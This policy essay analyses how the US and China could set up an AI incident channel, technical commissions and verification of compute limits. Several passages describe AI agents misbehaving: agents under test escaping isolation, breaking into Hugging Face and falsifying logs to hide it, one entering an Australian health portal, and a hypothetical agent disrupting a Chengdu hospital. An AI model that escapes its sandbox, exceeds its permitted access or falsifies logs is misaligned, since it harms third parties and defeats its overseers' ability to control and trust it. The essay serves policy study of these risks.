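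Vaynman argues that political upheaval in one country makes its rival less sure what it will do. If the rival had been certain the country would cheat, this doubt can make a deal worth the risk, provided that monitoring is strong. In 1987 American officials were arguing over whether Gorbachev was sincere, while Soviet advisers studied the Iran-Contra scandal for signs that Reagan's position was changing. Other historians of Reykjavik treat that scandal as one reason the larger bargain failed. Both explanations may be right, since Reagan needed less support at home for the INF Treaty than for abolishing all ballistic missiles.

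The two governments' other aims may matter as much as their relations. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that Washington and Moscow used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint global dominance. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, shows that the Nixon administration sought both stability and a competitive advantage from the ABM Treaty. An agreement may end when it stops serving such aims, however well its commission works.

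Comparing agreements at the same moment holds relations between the two countries constant. In 1980 the Senate was no longer considering SALT II, but the US and Soviet navies still met. In 2022 China suspended climate and maritime talks with the United States but left the science agreement in force. So relations alone do not decide what survives. But in both years the agreement that survived undisturbed was the less demanding one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of expert contact from the effect of lighter demands.

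### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Private companies build most of the leading AI systems, whereas governments owned the missiles covered by SALT and START and knew where they were, even if firms had made them. An AI company may discover a failure before any official does, so a government could break a promise to give warning without knowing it. This weakens the comparison with arms control considerably. The climate talks are a closer comparison, since national targets also depended on what companies did. The hacking promise is closer too, since Xi said he could not answer for every Chinese citizen.

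Software is also easy to copy. Once a crew had crushed a Soviet missile in front of American inspectors, that missile could not be used again. If a laboratory deletes a model, a copy may remain on another server or with a thief, and nobody can recall a model that its developer has published. Nuclear treaties are therefore a poor guide for agreements to destroy or cap AI systems. Copying weakens the comparison with hotlines and accident warnings much less, and it even gives the two governments more to warn each other about, since a dangerous model that escapes from one country can soon be running in the other.

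START I took nine years to negotiate. AI changes so quickly that an agreement naming particular models or tests could be out of date before it took effect. The ABM Treaty is a useful precedent because it provided for talks about future weapons. But its commission could not settle the dispute over space defences, and AI experts would have much less time.

Finally, the two governments have no agreed unit to count. SALT limited launchers, which satellites could see. Computing power is the most obvious unit for AI, and American export rules already use a version of it. But better methods let developers get more from the same chips, so a fixed limit on computing power would allow stronger systems every year. This seriously weakens the comparison with nuclear agreements for any numerical limit on AI. The governments could still agree to warn each other without a unit to count, just as the 1972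 naval rules worked without a fixed distance between ships.

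## The technical bodies an AI agreement would need in each government

The 1972 US–Soviet naval rules worked partly because both navies already had officers who understood ships and could speak for their service. Neither the US nor China has an obvious equivalent for AI. The US offices that test AI models have no legal power over the companies that build them, and the department leading the talks with China does not test models. The Chinese government has much stronger powers over its companies, but those powers are divided among several ministries, and its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes is a network of universities and laboratories, not a government office.

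### The American offices

The most likely source of American experts is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's standards agency. It opened under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce renamed it in June 2025 and told it to be the AI industry's main contact in government and to test models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI has tested both Chinese and American models, but its tests of companies' unreleased models depend on voluntary agreements. It also started with little money. Congress gave it about $10 million for 2024, while the British government launched its own institute with £100 million.

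The national laboratories have more specialists, and they can do classified work. The agency that runs the nuclear weapons laboratories has helped the AI company Anthropic build a filter that separates dangerous questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones. The laboratories have also worked with rivals, including in the joint nuclear tests of 1988 and the exchanges with China in the 1990s. But since April 2025 a federal law has barred Chinese citizens from the weapons laboratories without a special waiver, so any meetings would probably take place elsewhere.

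The State Department can negotiate an agreement and already runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, but it has no power to question AI companies. The Commerce Department has more power. Its export control bureau can demand records from exporters, and in 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to Commerce. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but a president could issue a similar one as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

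Treasury leads the talks because of Bessent. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) attributes his role partly to the trade teams' existing contacts and partly to the departure of David Sacks, who left his post as White House AI adviser in March. Treasury can trace money and impose sanctions, but it would have to borrow testers from Commerce. That could be awkward because Bessent and Commerce Secretary Lutnick disagree about China. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, and Bessent is more hawkish.

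American officials learn a good deal without legal powers. In May Bessent told CNBC that the government was discussing release dates with Google and OpenAI. But a company has fewer reasons to tell officials that it has lost control of a model than to tell them about an impressive new one.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the Force has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and that its charter includes a review of how the government learns about breaches, hacks and other incidents. The Force is supposed to recommend improvements "under existing authorities", which suggests it will not ask Congress for a reporting law. One of its leaders is the chairman of the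 Federal Trade Commission, which can order companies to answer written questions.

At its first meeting, the Force set up a committee on reporting and response, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. This committee could design the American end of the incident channel, though nobody has publicly given it that job. Clayton is a lawyer who has never worked in the technology industry, as Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) points out, so he would depend on his staff for technical advice. His other job, as head of American intelligence, is a bigger problem, because Chinese officials are unlikely to send him details of a laboratory accident.

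### The Chinese offices

The Foreign Ministry and Vice-Premier He Lifeng have led China's side of the talks. Neither has a staff of AI testers, but the vice-premier is senior enough to call on other ministries.

The Cyberspace Administration of China is the closest thing Beijing has to an AI regulator. A company must pass the agency's security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, and must explain its training data and algorithms if inspectors ask. Since November 2025 the agency has also required critical infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents within an hour, and most other organisations to report them within four hours. The agency is also a Party office that censors the internet, so members of Congress might object to any partnership with it.

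China's industry ministry writes technical standards, and its research academy tests AI models. The science ministry funds research and sets rules for ethical review. The police and the Ministry of State Security can obtain almost anything they want from a Chinese company.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025, represents China in discussions with foreign safety institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University, the industry ministry's academy and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. It has some of China's best-known AI scientists but no inspectors and no legal powers. The Shanghai laboratory has published its own tests for dangerous abilities, so its researchers are probably the closest counterparts to CAISI's testers. But the laboratory also builds models, so an American official who explained a test to its researchers would be explaining it to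 competitors of American companies.

| Task | United States | China | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead the talks | Treasury | He Lifeng, with the Foreign Ministry | Neither side's leaders have their own testers |
| Test models | CAISI and the national laboratories | The association's members, including the industry ministry's academy | Some Chinese testers also build models |
| Get information from companies | Commerce and the Federal Trade Commission, for limited purposes | The Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry and the police | Chinese powers are much broader |
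| Receive an urgent message | State's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, if given the job | The national computer emergency team, under the Cyberspace Administration | No agreed pair of offices |

Looking for a single Chinese counterpart to each American office would therefore be a mistake. CAISI and the Chinese association could compare test methods, but neither could promise that its country's companies would report an accident. The SALT commission is a simpler model. Each government could appoint one commissioner with a small permanent staff and the right to borrow experts from other departments. Each side would then know whom to call even if the other reorganised its AI offices again.

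### What a standing commission would do

The technical bodies' first task would be to agree on definitions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that AI needed "minimum guardrails", but that Trump told NBC "we didn't get into the definition".

Liu Chong directs a technology centre at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research institute with ties to the Ministry of State Security. He suggests that governments, companies and researchers in both countries start by developing a shared vocabulary of AI risk. They would have to decide how much autonomy is dangerous, which kinds of model behaviour count as security incidents, and when a developer should slow or stop training. He does not think either side needs to share its core technology or the parameters of its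 models. *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, by the Korean journalist 최, summarises his proposals from the South China Morning Post.

Liu is wary of fixed "red lines" because AI changes too fast for anyone to know where to draw them. He would instead adjust the response as the risk changes. This is sensible, but a government accused of breaking the agreement could claim that the standard had changed. A commission could reduce that problem by publishing the current definitions and revising them at set meetings, say every six months, so that both sides knew which version applied.

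Liu also wants American companies to lead in disclosing risks, since most of their best models are closed to outsiders. Washington could reply that although anyone can download many of China's best models, doing so reveals nothing about accidents inside Chinese laboratories.

The commission would also set the notification threshold. Three American analysts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, expects one trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate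 attacks using AI. She would have both leaders informed quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems or something similarly critical.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health data portal and obtained internal files. If the portal had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have required a warning, but Chan's might not have, because nobody reported serious harm. Triolo's trigger is easier to apply quickly, since a company can usually tell that its agent entered a system before it can tell what damage followed. But agents may soon enter systems without permission every day, and operators who receive too many trivial warnings would learn to ignore them. The two governments could combine the ideas by exchanging monthly lists of unauthorised entries and sending immediate warnings when an agent reaches a hospital, a power grid or a government network.

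None of these triggers clearly covers a military near miss. 水母网's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report, describes a case that CNN revealed in September. American forces were preparing to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report, written with help from a chatbot, had wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material. An officer checked the report just in time. If the ship had been Chinese, Beijing would have wanted to know. Such a case probably belongs in the military channel, but somebody has to decide that in advance.

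Comparing test methods would be easier. Suppose CAISI and a Chinese laboratory each design a test of whether an agent stays within the computers it is allowed to use. Both teams run both tests on a model that anyone can download, then compare scores. If one team finds ten escapes in a thousand attempts and the other finds eighty, they can look for the cause in their methods without revealing anything about their countries' secret models. American and Soviet scientists compared their methods similarly in 1988.

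The commission would also need strict rules for handling information. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. American companies worry that a warning describing an unrepaired software weakness could help Chinese hackers. Chinese rules require technology firms to report such weaknesses to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of Hand*, found that the ministry shares these reports with bodies under the Ministry of State Security. Chinese companies have the same reason to worry about Clayton.

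### What private experts have already drafted

The commission could build on earlier unofficial talks. Since 2019 Brookings and Tsinghua University have held Track 2 talks on AI and national security, and the participants have compiled a joint glossary of AI terms. In 2023 researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic met Chinese experts privately in Geneva, as the Financial Times later reported.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in Britain in October 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, leading Western and Chinese scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, proposed five red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power improperly, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself, or deceive its makers about its abilities. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants asked governments to agree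 on red lines that others could verify.

These statements are useful because scientists from both countries signed the same words, which their governments did not manage in September 2026. But the scientists could leave the difficult words undefined. An official applying the line on cyberattacks would need to know how much harm is serious, and whether an attack still counts if a human had told the agents to practise hacking a different target.

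In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when many of them broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. Reuters, as cited by VOA, reported that the agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

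The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, Washington could not have used an incident channel to warn Beijing during the attack or for a week afterwards, because nobody in Washington would have known that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible.

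### A hospital in Chengdu

A similar accident could begin in the United States. At midnight Washington time, an American company is testing several hundred agents on a network its engineers think is sealed. One agent gets out and enters the network of a large hospital in Chengdu, where it is early afternoon. By the third hour, doctors cannot open laboratory results and the hospital is postponing operations. The hospital's engineers assume that criminals want a ransom.

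In the fourth hour, the hospital reports the attack to the Chinese authorities. By the eighth hour, government specialists have traced the traffic to rented servers in Virginia. The company still does not know that anything is wrong, so a channel used only for warnings from the country responsible would carry no message. The victim's government must also be able to use the channel to ask questions. Beijing sends a short message with the time of the attack and the addresses of the servers, and asks whether Washington knows the source.

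When a message from Beijing reaches Washington, the officer on duty first has to decide whether it is real. A forger with a good AI model could imitate a Chinese official's voice or writing, perhaps to find out which systems American companies are testing. Email and ordinary telephone calls are therefore poor choices. An AI channel could instead use fixed equipment and regular test messages, like the Washington–Moscow hotline, with codes that the two sides exchange in person. Without these codes, the officer may spend hours asking the embassy in Beijing to confirm the message.

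By the tenth hour, the officer knows the message is real but not whom to call. The servers belong to a cloud company that rents them to thousands of customers, and its lawyers want a court order before they identify the customer. CAISI's staff know people at the leading laboratories and start calling them, but a smaller company might not be on their list. A law that required every developer of powerful agents to keep an emergency contact, and every cloud company to answer requests like the officer's within an hour, would prevent much of the day's delay.

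The right company finds the stray agent in the fourteenth hour and shuts down the test. It may still hesitate to tell the government for fear of lawsuits or a criminal investigation. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, but the reports go to a state office and are usually due within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under that law, loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so a lawyer could argue that some postponed operations in Chengdu don't qualify.

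Suppose the company reports anyway. In the sixteenth hour, officials at Treasury, State and the White House discuss whether the incident is serious enough to tell Beijing that an American company caused it. Under Triolo's trigger, it clearly is. Under a threshold of serious harm, they have to find out how badly the hospital is affected, and the people who know are in Chengdu. Officials who fear an embarrassing headline could easily wait until morning. The agreement can prevent this delay by naming hospitals in its text and letting the duty officer send the first warning without a minister's permission.

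Washington sends the warning in the eighteenth hour. It says that a private company lost control of an agent during a test, that the government did not order the attack, and that the company has stopped it. Beijing has good reason to doubt this, since an American intelligence agency caught inside a Chinese hospital's computers would tell the same story. Washington can make the warning more believable by sending a list of the machines the agent touched and the times, which Chinese specialists can compare with the hospital's own records. The hospital's records are especially important because the agents in the July breach tried to falsify logs, so the company's list may be wrong even if no one in Washington is lying.

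A matching list would show that Washington is sharing real records, but not that the test was an accident. To establish that, Beijing would need useful answers over the following days to questions such as whether the agent left a copy of itself in the hospital or sent patient records to the company. The company may refuse to explain how its agent works, and the hospital may be unable to send its logs because China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data to foreign courts or police without official approval. The specialists could get around part of this by exchanging "hashes", short codes calculated from files. If two hashes match, the files are almost certainly the same, and neither side has to show the other what is in them.

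Chinese officials might also leave the warning unanswered for political reasons, as they have done with military calls, if the accident happened a week after an American arms sale to Taiwan. Washington should therefore send the list of affected machines with its first message, because the hospital needs it whatever the state of relations.

The failures would come in a different order if a Chinese AI agent entered an American hospital's computer systems. Chinese officials could quickly find the company responsible and make it answer questions. But they might not tell Washington, because they might prefer to repair the damage quietly or wait for instructions from senior leaders. The hospital might also be slow to report the incident. A 2022 law will give critical infrastructure operators up to 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident once its implementing rules take effect.

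It is unclear how much of this is in place. Kevin Rudd, the president of the Asia Society, told Chinese state television in the report published on 5 October that he understood the channel was already running. Neither government has confirmed that, and Bessent's November speech suggests otherwise. Arab48 (2026) reports that when Bessent described the channel's purpose before the September summit, he mentioned uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, which would cover the accident in Chengdu.

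### Verifying more than warnings

Both governments would know fairly soon whether the channel worked. A promise to test every powerful model before release, or to stay below a limit on training, would be much harder to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that governments could eventually check such rules for projects that use thousands of advanced chips. It describes six largely independent methods, based on security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to chips, and people, such as whistleblowers. But it warns that engineers have yet to build many of the devices or test them against determined cheats.

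Chip records are the most practical place to start. Manufacturers know how many chips they sell, and a chip's reply to a signal can help show roughly where it is. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives in 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the sender. The reply doesn't show what the chip is doing, however, and records would miss smuggled chips. Washington would also need figures from Chinese factories to count the chips China makes.

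Inspectors in a data centre could count the chips and measure how much power they use. Large sites are hard to hide, because 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about 140 megawatts with cooling, as much as a small city. But 1,000 of them need only about 1.4 megawatts and could sit in an ordinary industrial building. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, then 1,000 chips perform about 10²⁴ in

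10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that same number of calculations as the limit for training a model. One hidden building could therefore break the limit in a month. For this reason, the proposal would require owners to register any group of more than 16 H100 chips, which would fill only two servers. A rule that strict would apply to thousands of companies and universities, and neither government seems likely to accept it soon.

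Inspectors would learn the most by checking the computation the chips performed. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run, and inspectors repeat small parts of it to see whether the record and the snapshots agree. They could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a secret project uses 1 percent of the chips in a data centre, the chance that a sample of n chips misses it is about 0.99ⁿ, which is 5 percent for a sample of 300.

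The calculation assumes that every chip saves honest snapshots, and nobody has shown that a chip can do this while a government with skilled engineers tries to tamper with it. Modern training methods may also be hard to detect. Developers increasingly improve a model by having it attempt millions of problems and rewarding the good attempts. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which look much like ordinary customer use, so an inspector who measured only power or network traffic might not be able to tell training from use. Repeating parts of the work would be more reliable, but inspectors would have to handle the company's model, so they would need something like the information barriers that weapons scientists built for inspecting warheads.

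A commission could test these ideas before anyone relied on them. The host could run declared and undeclared jobs on a few hundred older chips, and the visitors could try to tell the two kinds of job apart with their own equipment. If the visitors failed, both governments would learn at little expense that they were not ready to sign a limit.

### What the experts could safely discuss

Many American officials would object that China would learn too much from such meetings. The objection is reasonable, because a good method for controlling an AI model can also make it a better product, and the laboratory exchanges of the 1990s ended amid similar fears. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation harder. He still thinks dialogue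 could help both governments understand the risks.

The danger of technical cooperation depends on the subject. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask whether work on a subject would advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side a chance to do harm. They find that verification methods and shared procedures may be suitable for cooperation. The US and China can use the same questions to sort the subjects of a channel between them.

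| | Subjects | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Emergency contacts, message formats, definitions, published tests, addresses of machines an agent has attacked | The other side already has the information or cannot use it to build a stronger model |
| Doubtful | Unpublished tests for hacking or biological risks, causes of an accident, designs for monitoring devices | Useful for safety, but may show where to find a dangerous ability or how to defeat a safeguard |
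| Unsafe | Model parameters, training methods, unrepaired software weaknesses, answers to weapons questions | Would directly help a competitor, a hacker or a weapons designer |

Bessent expects an exchange of "best practices" for testing, which falls partly under "safe" and partly under "doubtful". Experts can explain how many times they repeat a test, how they stop a model from recognising that it is being tested, and who decides whether it passes. They should withhold the hardest test questions about making a virus.

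Some subjects that seem risky to discuss may become safe with precautions. A company could describe the cause of an accident after repairing the weakness, and engineers could publish the design of a monitoring device so that both sides can look for faults in it. Security officers could clear a list of subjects in advance, as they did for the laboratory exchanges of the 1990s. But they would have to update the list much more often, and they would need their own AI specialists to tell them when a harmless subject had become dangerous.

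## How leaders' meetings and successive agreements could be arranged

The specialists who would run an incident channel need orders from someone who can also direct the police, the armed forces and the AI companies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that a leader's endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can follow it through. Trump and Xi did not have such a channel by mid-November 2026, and their governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters reports cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

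### What the presidents should sign

A president's signature helps most where one ministry cannot give orders to another. Asia Society notes that China's foreign and commerce ministries can take part in AI talks but cannot direct the security services, the military or the economic planners. Xi can direct all of them. In Washington, several departments want to lead on advanced AI, and only Trump can decide which of them answers a message from China. The two presidents should therefore sign a short text that names one responsible office on each side and orders other departments to help it. They should also sign any rule on weapons, since Trump commands the American armed forces and Xi chairs the Central Military Commission.

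Ministers or agency heads can sign the definitions, message formats and lists of tests. A new president has less reason to drop an agreement signed at this level, such as the 1972 naval rules, than one closely associated with the previous president, such as the Paris Agreement. But a ministers' agreement can be too narrow. The police and justice officials who ran the 2015 hacking dialogue could not make China's intelligence service answer questions. One presidential order followed by several ministers' agreements would reduce both problems, though a later president could still revoke the order.

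### Statement, executive agreement or treaty

A joint statement is enough to begin with. Officials can write one in weeks and correct it when the first tests go wrong. But a joint statement is also easy to abandon. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) gives the example of Russia, which in 2023 stopped reporting on its forces under the Vienna Document, a set of European rules for sharing military information.

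Once the warning procedures work, the two governments could turn them into a binding executive agreement, but that agreement would not oblige American companies to tell Washington anything. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and that bills on the subject have stalled in Congress. Without such a law, a president who promised Beijing full warnings would risk being unable to keep the promise, which Putnam called involuntary defection.

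A treaty needs 67 Senate votes if all senators are present, but even that much support may not keep the US in it. George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty without asking the Senate. For limits on AI development, a better choice might be an agreement that both houses approve by ordinary majorities, as they did with the Interim Agreement of 1972. Both houses would have to pass laws anyway to bind companies and pay for inspectors.

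The president may not be free to choose the form of an agreement on weapons, because the Arms Control and Disarmament Act requires a treaty or a law for any agreement that limits American forces or weapons in a militarily significant way. The Act would probably not cover a statement that repeated existing Pentagon policy on human control, but it might cover a ban on some kinds of autonomous weapon.

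It is hard to predict how the Congress that meets in January 2027 would vote. The Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections, and some Democrats want to go much further than Trump. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Other members distrust any agreement with Beijing. In China the choice of instrument matters less, because the Party leadership would approve any important text before anyone signed it.

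### Yearly summits or a finished text

In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a sceptical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) accepts that summits give departments a strong incentive to finish their work. A fixed yearly meeting also means that neither president has to ask for one after a quarrel. Beijing values the meetings. In the Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, Foreign Minister Wang Yi calls them the "anchor" of the relationship and counts three meetings and five phone calls between Trump's return to office and the end of Xi's September visit.

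With frequent summits, officials always need something to announce, and they may announce a measure before it works. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. Harding would judge a summit by whether China has carried out its earlier promises. He notes that Chinese purchases of American soybeans, agreed in May, had only recently picked up when he wrote in September.

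The two presidents could meet every year, perhaps on the sidelines of a G20 or Asia-Pacific summit, and sign an AI text only after specialists had tried it out. In years when they signed nothing, they would receive a one-page account of which promises each side had kept. Meeting only when a text was ready would mean fewer empty announcements, but either government could then prevent a summit by delaying the text. Leaders would also lose the chance to break a deadlock, as Gorbachev did at Reykjavik without an agreed text.

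### Personal rapport and envoys

Trump and Xi both currently benefit from their rapport. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that "Trump is Xi's best option", because divisions within Trump's administration are driving the new chip restrictions. If she is right, Beijing is relying on Trump to restrain his own government, and he leaves office in January 2029. Trump is 80 and Xi is 73, so illness could end the arrangement sooner.

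Each president could appoint an envoy for AI with direct access to him. A good envoy could get an answer on a disputed definition within a day and would know what his president might trade for it. Bessent and He Lifeng already have that access, but they also have tariffs to negotiate, and Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to be stretched. Asia Society suggests that a new White House AI adviser could be a natural contact for American agencies and foreign governments. On the Chinese side, it names Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who holds a post in the Party commission above the Cyberspace Administration.

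An envoy takes his knowledge with him when he leaves. A career deputy who stays through a change of president would help preserve it. An envoy may also withhold information from the specialists, as Kissinger did with Smith. A rule that the technical commissioner sees every record would help prevent this.

Asia Society says the 2024 Geneva talks ended mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran them, without institutions that understood and had authority over the models. That is probably only part of the explanation, since the climate working group had plenty of specialists and still stopped meeting each time Trump took office. Setting a date in the agreement for a session in spring 2029 might help, because the next president would then have to cancel a meeting rather than just not arrange one.

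### A possible sequence

The steps below are an illustration, and neither government has proposed them as a plan.

| Step | Precondition | Leaders' act | Experts' task | Sign that the next step is justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Incident warning | Companies tell their own government about serious failures | Name one office in each country and order it to answer at any hour | Define an incident, agree on message formats, send test messages | Six months of answered tests and a useful reply to at least one real question |
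| 2. Testing practice | Security officers have cleared a list of subjects | Authorise ministers to sign | Run the same tests on a public model and explain any differences | Each team can reproduce the other's results, and neither side finds a serious leak |
| 3. Human control of weapons | The militaries agree on what a "major" operation is | Sign a written rule | Decide what the human must see and how much time he needs | Both militaries issue matching orders and explain them to each other |
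| 4. Joint exercises | The channel has stayed open through a political quarrel | Approve the scenario and admit foreign specialists | Rehearse an escaped agent; look for planted cheating in a small data centre | Inspectors find most of the planted cheating without learning secrets |
| 5. Limits on development | Reliable detection, and laws that bind companies | Sign a binding agreement and get it approved at home | Choose what to count, inspect, update thresholds | Inspections support renewal at the end of each term |

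The first step is harder than it looks. Lee and Hedlin think both governments must first get better information from their own companies, and the United States does not yet have it. Defining an "incident" will also take work. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether the term means a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash.

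For the second step, Asia Society suggests starting with nuclear and biological misuse, because neither government wants a third party to acquire such weapons. It considers hacking a more sensitive subject, given American complaints about Chinese intrusions. The teams could compare their methods for testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests, without exchanging the dangerous answers.

The third step would turn the spoken understanding from Shenzhen into a rule. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Officers could begin with twenty written cases, such as a ship's gun firing at a missile, or a program that recommends an air strike and gives the commander two minutes to agree. Each military would mark the cases in which a human must decide. They could base the rule on the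 cases where their answers matched and debate the rest. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council wants something similar, telling VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war, and that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price".

The sequence has a weakness that Downs and his co-authors would recognise, which is that keeping easy promises shows little about whether governments will keep hard ones. Two governments might exchange warnings faithfully for years and still cheat on a limit that deprived them of a military advantage. Only the fourth step tests whether inspectors can catch cheating, and it also needs the most technical preparation. Specialists should therefore start building and testing the inspection equipment during the first step, in their own countries if necessary, even though the joint exercise comes later.

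### The calendar to January 2029

Trump and Xi could use their Miami meeting in mid-December to name the two offices, which would take one sentence and little bargaining. Anything larger would probably get caught up in the tariff talks, so officials might do better to sign it after dealing with the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027.

The Chinese Communist Party will hold its next congress in the autumn of 2027 and choose a new Politburo. He Lifeng, who was born in 1955, will be well past 68, the age at which members have usually retired, although Xi has made exceptions. In the months before the congress, officials who hope for promotion may avoid any agreement that a rival could call soft on Washington. New ministers would normally take office the following March.

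That leaves two fairly good periods. In the first half of 2027, the governments could open the channel and begin comparing tests. In the spring and summer of 2028, a new Chinese team could finish a written rule on weapons and hold a first exercise. American politicians will then focus on the election on 7 November 2028, and a new president will take office on 20 January 2029.

If negotiations began at the end of November 2026, the current US president would have just under 26 months left in office. Talks as long as those for SALT I would then end in May 2029, under the next president. Asia Society expects even a loose set of modest measures to take at least one to two years. Limits on development are therefore unlikely before 2029 unless an accident frightens both governments.

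### How far AI could move during the talks

SALT I took 30 months. METR measures progress by the length of task that a system completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, it grows during 30 months by a factor of

2^(30/4) = 2^7.5 ≈ 181

A system that could do one day's work when the talks began could do about 180 days' work, or most of a working year, by the time the presidents signed.

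The doubling time is uncertain, and small differences in it matter a lot. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated it at 89 days since 2024, while the longer record from 2019 to 2025 gives about seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute, using a stricter version of METR's measure, estimated it at a little over four months.

| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 30 months |
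|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 4 times | 17 times | About 1,200 times |
| 4 months | 3 times | 8 times | About 180 times |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | About 20 times |

METR also says that its current tasks cannot reliably measure systems that handle more than about 16 hours of work, so it is uncertain whether the trend is continuing. Task length also doesn't measure how dangerous a system is. Still, a twenty-fold change would be enough to make a list of "powerful" models obsolete before the two governments signed it.

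This is less of a problem for simpler agreements. The US and Soviet navies settled their 1972 rules in two short sessions. A duty to warn the other government when an agent has entered a hospital's network also stays useful as agents improve. Thresholds, lists of tests and descriptions of models go out of date fastest.

Governments can put those parts in a technical annex that experts may amend. New START worked partly this way, since its commission could change the treaty's technical protocol if the change did not affect either side's substantive rights or obligations. That condition could be hard to meet for AI, because a new threshold changes who has to report. The presidents could approve a range in advance, say between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ calculations used to train a model, and let the experts choose a figure within it each year.

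Short, renewable terms are another remedy, but they should not end just after a presidential inauguration. A two-year agreement signed early in 2027 would expire early in 2029, while a new president was still appointing his staff. Biden had 16 days after his inauguration to extend New START before it expired. A three-year term would give the next president about a year to arrange a renewal. A late renewal could also interrupt the work, as when inspections stopped for 14 months after START I expired, so the old annex should stay in force until both sides accept a new one.

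If the doubling time is four months, experts would face roughly a threefold change at each scheduled six-month review. Either side should also be able to call an early review, since a new model may surprise everyone just three weeks after a scheduled one.

### Small steps, a large agreement or none

Many specialists on US–China relations favour small steps. War on the Rocks treats the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and reduce the risk of accidental conflict without restricting anyone's AI. It argues that arms control has poor prospects because AI has so many civilian uses, cheating is hard to detect, and neither government knows what advantage it would be giving up. It adds that routine contact can provide early warning, since a change in the other side's usual behaviour may mean trouble.

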